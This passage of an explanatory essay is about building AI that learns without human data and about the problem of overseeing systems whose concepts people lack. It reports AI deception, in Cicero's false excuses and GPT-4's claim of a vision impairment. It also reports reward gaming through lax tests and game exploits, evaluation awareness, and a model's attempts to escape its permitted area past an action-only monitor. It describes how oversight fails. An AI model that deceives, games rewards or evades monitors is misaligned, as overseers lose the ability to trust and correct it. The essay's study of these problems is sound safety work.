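Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company devoted to this approach. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Its investors at Sequoia Capital describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. Huang and Lin stress in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*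 that it would have no pretraining, and Sequoia adds in *Ineffable Intelligence* that it would learn without relying on human data.

In April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sequoia and Lightspeed Ventures led the round, and Sovereign AI, a UK government fund, invested too. In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

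By September the company had hired six senior people it calls cofounders. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which depended heavily on human games. Oh, who will lead reinforcement learning, was also among the first researchers to use AI to discover new learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its own research. Kahn describes the cofounders' roles and the company's finances, but no finished system or experimental result.

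The investors' description goes further than the 2025 paper, whose main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. It also makes the paper's safety plan harder to carry out. A network that turns "improve my fitness" into a reward has to understand the request, but the meanings of English words are human conventions, which a system can't learn by practicing alone. Either the superlearner would have to learn language by interacting with people, or the company would have to add a component trained on human text. User feedback is also a human prior, so a system with no human priors would have no way to find out what its users wanted.

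Silver regards the risks as serious. Byrnes notes that Silver has endorsed the view that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Byrnes has asked him to go beyond the paper's sketch and publish a specific reward function in enough detail for others to look for flaws.

### Human text as a source of norms

Language models have a source of norms that the superlearner would lack. Byrnes expects the worst from agents trained only on reward, but he is less worried about the language models of 2025 because the two kinds of system learn differently from watching people.

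Suppose an agent sees a man join a queue and leave with an ice cream, and learns that queueing leads to ice cream. This gives it a reason to queue if it wants ice cream and has no faster way to get it, but no reason to think that pushing in would be wrong. Most people feel some pull to do as others do, and Byrnes attributes this to social drives that the agent doesn't have. Such an agent would follow a convention only as long as doing so helped it get what it wanted. If following norms helps in 95% of situations, the agent has learned nothing that would make it follow them in the other 5%.

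Pretraining, by contrast, turns what a network observes into what it does. When the next letter in a text is "a", the network adjusts its weights to produce "a" in that context. A network that has read millions of polite replies to questions will tend to reply politely, even if politeness has never earned it a reward. Because a language model gets its habits from people in this way, Byrnes accepts its apparent kindness, with caveats, as some evidence of how it will behave.

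On this view, pretraining gives a model many human-like characters, from patient teachers to swindlers, and later training makes some of them more likely to appear. The formula used by the Diplomacy program Diplodocus can illustrate the promise and limits of this approach. It makes an action's probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), where τ would now be the model's behaviour after pretraining and λ the weight of a penalty for departing from it.

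A hypothetical model can solve a task honestly or cheat, and cheating earns 0.5 more reward. One version learned from human text and starts by cheating 1% of the time, while another has no human prior and starts at 50%.

| λ | Cheating, starting from text | Cheating, starting without a prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

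The norm inherited from text makes a great difference when the penalty is strong but almost none when it is weak, since both versions then cheat nearly every time. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. A system can learn a norm from human text, but training will override it if the reward for breaking it is large enough.

### Evidence that human examples prevent exploits

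An experiment with the video game Minecraft shows that the choice of human examples can affect whether a program cheats. Researchers trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then rewarded it for making increasingly advanced tools. A player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough will see the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but it still earned the reward. The network that had imitated all kinds of play learned this trick and never made a real crafting table, so it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe.

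Another version, which had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games, when players nearly always make basic tools, didn't use the trick. The researchers suggest that it already knew how to craft properly, so it could reach the larger rewards that need real tools. If they are right, the human examples prevented cheating by making honest play more rewarding. That is useful, but a norm against cheating would have to hold even when cheating earned more reward.

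The penalties for departing from human behaviour in Diplomacy and driving are closer to what we want from a norm, because people supplied good examples and training kept the system's behaviour close to them.

### Evidence that human text carries deceit

Human text also shows how people deceive each other. Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in writing, was trained not to state false plans. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop it, says in an account published by Dharna and colleagues that it misled people anyway. A filter removed messages that would harm its position, so when Cicero planned to betray an ally, it often sent nothing. On the next turn it would apologise and say it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from its training data, where people often say this after a silence. Many players believed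 it and kept cooperating.

Cicero got that lie from the human examples, not from being rewarded for it. The examples contain false excuses as well as sincere apologies, and a program can imitate the words without checking whether they are true.

In a 2023 safety test, the language model GPT-4 needed someone to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker hired to solve it asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Early press reports exaggerated the episode, since the researchers had suggested hiring a worker and passed the messages on themselves, but the model came up with the lie itself. A system that had never read human text could hardly have known that poor eyesight would make a convincing excuse.

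Human knowledge can also make a program better at finding exploits. The program that ate yellow mould in NetHack got part of its reward from a language model's common-sense judgement of what looked like progress. That judgement helped it explore far enough to find the hallucination trick, but gave it no reason to reject the false victory.

### Whether strong reinforcement learning wears norms away

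In April 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models got most of their abilities from pretraining, but that "sociopathic" behaviour was becoming more common as developers added more reinforcement learning. One example at the time was the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3. Byrnes considered that a minor problem that companies could soon fix with ordinary methods. He worried more about later systems whose behaviour would come almost entirely from reward.

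The clearest measurement of this drift comes from Diplomacy, where programs trained without a penalty for departing from human play moved steadily away from it. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can erode habits learned from humans, but a model might lose habits of play and still remain honest if honesty did not reduce its reward.

Developers could strengthen the penalty, but the ceiling argument would then apply in a new form. The penalty depends only on how rarely people would take an action, and people rarely play a move like Move 37 or eat yellow mould to find the Oracle, because neither occurs to them. A penalty strong enough to suppress an exploit like eating the mould would also suppress a discovery like Move 37. To allow one and forbid the other, somebody has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is a discovery or an exploit.

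## Overseeing a system whose concepts its overseers lack

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid proposes 1,000 actions its overseer can't explain. Of these, 950 are improvements and 50 are harmful, but the overseer doesn't know which are which. Vetoing them all would lose the 950 improvements, and approving them all would let through the 50 harmful actions. A check that blocks 80% of the harmful actions and mistakenly blocks 10% of the improvements would let through 855 improvements and 10 harmful actions.

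The best policy depends on how much damage a harmful action does. If each improvement is worth one unit, the totals are:

| Policy | Each harmful action costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust everything | 900 | 450 | −4,050 |
| Use the check | 845 | 755 | −145 |

The check does better than either extreme when a harmful action causes a loss of between about 2.4 and 85.5 units. If one mistake could black out a country for weeks, the veto remains the best policy until someone finds a better check.

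These figures hold only if the system doesn't adapt. If training rewards it whenever an action passes, it will learn to favour actions the check misses, and the share of harmful actions caught will fall below 80%. A second check with the same error rates would cut the harmful actions that pass from ten to two, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If both depend on what the same people can understand, they will probably miss the same things.

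### Asking the system

An overseer who can't judge an action might get the missing information from the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery and protects a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

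Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera while the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must have taken the fake or the interference into account. This information is latent, meaning the network uses it in its calculations but doesn't show it in its output. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable system finds plans that fool them.

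They consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the network's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator works out from the network's activity where the diamond is.
- A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

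The translator and the simulator give different answers only when a person would misjudge the case, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. Labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator. If people label 9,900 of 10,000 training cases correctly, a perfect translator matches 9,900 of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by looking for any conceivable case in which they fail. One idea is to have a skilled operator devise deceptive plans and label them truthfully, so that a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make mistakes in training. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who considers everything a person could think of. It would pass training and still miss a plan based on physics that no person knows.

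Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the translator. A simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the video, while a translator needs only to locate a few concepts in the network, so a penalty on complexity might help. This fails if the network is so large and so unlike human thought that translation is more complicated than imitation. Another penalty targets inconsistency. Given two nearly identical plans, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, a reporter that mentions only the obvious case is probably a simulator. They conclude that none of the penalties they examine is enough in the worst case.

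The work contains no experiments, and its counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Its main contribution is to show that a system's good answers to questions people can check are weak evidence that it will answer honestly when they can't check.

### Why concept mismatch makes this worse

In the simplest case, the network records what is at each point of space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. Translation is then easy, because the translator can find the diamond's coordinates and look up which of these places contains them.

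Concept mismatch means no such simple rule exists. The network might represent only atoms, or it might predict a society's future from large-scale patterns without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the network's internal quantities don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. The more complicated the translation, the more likely training is to produce the simulator instead. ARC, the research centre that published the work, says in its announcement that the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

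Evidence from games suggests that the mismatch between a system's concepts and its overseers' can be partial. Probes could read Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero's network fairly well, but not some concepts involving pawns. An overseer could probably get useful answers about some concepts but not others, without always knowing which.

Even a perfect translator would pass on the system's mistakes. KataGo, a Go program, usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost a ring of stones. A faithful report of that estimate would have misled its overseer.

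A language model trained on human text already predicts what people would write, so it has most of what a human simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues note that as these models surpass people, it will become less clear whether their words explain their own beliefs or predict what a person would say. A system trained without human text would have no ready-made model of human opinion, but it might have fewer concepts that translate into human words.

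### Strengthening the overseer

Overseers might keep up with a stronger system with help from AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano compared one way to provide this help, iterated amplification, to AlphaGo Zero, whose network learns from the better moves its search finds. In iterated amplification, a person with many copies of an AI assistant takes the place of the search. The person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the next round uses copies of the improved assistant.

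Suppose a person can reliably review ten pages of a technical plan. With ten assistants who have learned to do the same, the person can cover 100 pages, and with ten who have learned to review 100 pages each, the person can cover 1,000. This approach suits unsurveyable plans, which people can't follow solely because of their length.

Small errors add up, however. If each ten-page review is right 99% of the time, all 100 reviews of a 1,000-page plan will be right only 37% of the time. In Go, the result of the finished game corrects mistaken estimates. There may be no equivalent final result to show whether a plan is good for people, so errors from one round can become training data for the next.

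It is also uncertain whether people can divide a question that depends on an unfamiliar concept. Christiano and colleagues object that, even if the assistants are honest and help people learn as fast as possible, teaching people everything a network has learned might take far more computation than training the network did. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. Developers would then be tempted to use the system that doesn't explain its predictions.

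Debate is another way to help the overseer. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the systems can train by self-play. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. The judge might then have to assess only the step on which the debaters finally disagree.

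*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. With the debaters' help, human judges answered 88% of questions about the text correctly, compared with 60% without it. But these judges lacked information rather than concepts, and quoting a decisive sentence is easier than teaching a judge an unfamiliar concept.

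Results from 2025 suggest that debate works less well as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and colleagues, measured how models of different strengths performed in four oversight games and used fitted curves to estimate an overseer's chance of success. Against a system 400 Elo points stronger, that chance was about 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, and larger gaps lowered it further. Debate is therefore far too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

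A dishonest debater can also present an argument so long that its opponent can't find the error in it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this with rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer much, and real questions may not meet that condition.

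### Rewarding only steps that people approve

Both methods try to improve the overseer's judgement of a finished plan. MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2025, instead removes the incentive to form long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, whereas MONA counts only the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's opinion of whether the step will be useful.

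A program might first write tests for a piece of software and then write the software. Its overseer gives thorough tests an approval score of 0.8 and lax ones 0.5. The software will later pass 60% of the thorough tests but all the lax ones, and the share it passes is the program's second score. Ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.5 for lax ones, so the program learns to write lax tests. Under MONA, the later score doesn't affect the choice of tests, so the program learns to write thorough ones, which have the higher approval score. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with language models. Ordinary training made the tests easier to pass, while MONA avoided this without anyone having to detect the exploitation.

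MONA also prevents the program from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. If an overseer had scored AlphaGo's Move 37 as a mistake under MONA, the eventual win could not have offset that score. The method therefore keeps the limit imposed by human prejudgement, which Silver and Sutton want to remove. Better-informed overseers would raise that limit, so MONA could be combined with amplification or debate. MONA doesn't prevent a system from exploiting a mistake in the overseer's approval if the system can do so in a single step.

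### Checking results without understanding them

Overseers can check some results without understanding how the AI reached them. A proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has understood, because people agreed in advance on what the theorem means. Similarly, an overseer can test a new battery by measuring how much charge it holds after a thousand cycles, without knowing why the AI chose its materials.

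This approach would have allowed Move 37, and it doesn't reduce performance when the test covers everything people care about. It fails in the SmartVault because the video only partly measures whether the diamond is safe. It can also miss flaws that ordinary use doesn't expose. KataGo won for years before its blind spot was found, and researchers found it only by training an opponent to look for it.

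Detecting rare harms also takes many trials. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, an overseer would still have a 5% chance of seeing 30,000 harmless actions in a row. That calculation assumes that future actions resemble the tested ones, which would be false for a system that behaves differently when tested. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. This makes good test results harder to interpret, though it isn't evidence that the model behaved better as a result.

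### New words for machine concepts

If overseers lack a concept, they could try to learn it and give it a name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words, or neologisms, for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. For example, Go players can use the term "shoulder hit" to discuss a whole class of moves without listing every position in which one occurs.

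A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers can teach it a new word by adding a new list and adjusting only those numbers, using examples of the concept it names. Hewitt and colleagues did this with one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes them more varied.

Both words stand for concepts people already had, so the demonstration shows that people can give a model a new word for a known idea, but not that the method can teach people an unknown one. A follow-up from later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, comes closer. Its researchers asked a model to describe its new words in ordinary language, then gave each description to a model as an instruction to see whether it had the same effect as the word. Some descriptions worked even though people saw no connection between them and the concept.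 The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". They are small, direct examples of concept mismatch, and a person who read one would wrongly think they understood the word.

People can't learn a concept from its name alone. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had examples but no names, which was also a problem. An overseer would probably need both names and examples, followed by a test of whether they can predict what the system will do in new cases. Teaching also takes time, and a system that keeps learning could develop new concepts faster than people can learn the old ones.

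### Keeping people in the research

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta's AI research laboratory, proposes a way to stop the gap from opening. It argues for building AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that improves itself without them. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, so that human understanding grows along with the system's ability. Developers would measure how well a system collaborates and train it to do better, as they already do for coding.

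They give two reasons for collaboration. It should be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and a good assistant could reduce the trial and error that past advances required. It should also be safer, because people can redirect the work at every stage. They contrast this with Silver and Sutton's "era of experience", in which agents design and run experiments by themselves. They also list open problems with training a model on its own output, including that it "can drift away from human reasoning without strong priors".

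Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiments, and its argument about speed may eventually stop holding. The argument depends on AI not yet being able to do the research alone, but Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once human participation slows the work down, it will no longer serve both speed and safety, and a developer who wants to keep people involved will have to accept slower progress.

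Taking part in research also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but by the end Claude was far ahead of him. The collaboration still left someone who could explain the ideas the proof started from, which an overseer would not have if the system had worked alone.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Unlike AlphaZero, many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and a person or another AI can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. This benefit comes from a human prior, since a system that had never learned a human language would have no reason to think in one.

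In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and other organisations, describe the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought as a unique opportunity for safety. They note that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Reasoning can stop being useful to an overseer because people can't read it, or because it leaves out what matters. R1-Zero's mixture of Chinese and English was a mild case of unreadability, and rewarding the use of a single language largely corrected it with little loss of performance. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns readable reasoning that leaves things out.

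In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, even when researchers asked them to change it. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead anyone. By September, according to The Stack, OpenAI was warning customers that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning could be monitored. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and a lead author of the joint paper, wrote that such monitoring had "no good substitute now". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, another author of the joint paper, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

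AISI measured the change in its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 gives the main figures:

- Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
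- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often they do it without instructions.
- In a simulation with weak protections, a monitor that saw only a model's actions missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its permitted area, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model had its safeguards turned off, and still refused to try in 64% of runs.

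The first result matters most for concept mismatch because it concerns how much thinking a model can do without translating any of it into words. A second team got a similar result on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so much of the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

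Reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more without written reasoning after pretraining that made them better at predicting text, and after certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they wrote. So although learning from human text gives a model a readable way to reason, learning from it very well reduces the model's need to reason in writing. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent, but notes that its two measures are imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor can catch.

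AISI still considers monitoring valuable when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In the simulation, the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. However, the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

There is no mature replacement either. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises an earlier AISI study based on interviews with 25 experts. The study found that current oversight relies on properties that models happen to have, and identified more than twenty ways in which these could disappear. For example, future systems might store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. Methods that examine a network's internal activity are promising, and developers have begun using simple probes in some products, but according to the study, the more advanced methods are not yet ready for most safety-critical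 uses. The experts disagreed about how common non-human concepts are in today's models and how much they matter.

Developers may be able to train models to show more of their reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

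H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the reasoning C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model gives an unsafe answer half the time, the uncertainty about whether the next answer will be unsafe is 1 bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict this with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies 0.53 bits. In tests on three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, the method improved monitoring of all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with no such damage.

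Mutual information doesn't depend on who can read the reasoning. The Hanabi programs' private hints, for example, were highly informative to a partner with the same training and misleading to everyone else. But Bakker and Anwar's monitors got better at predicting unsafe answers, so the models in these tests had not simply invented a private code. A developer could rule out such a code by rewarding only reasoning that a separate monitor can use, but that would teach the model to write whatever satisfies the monitor, which is the pressure Bakker and Anwar designed their reward to avoid.
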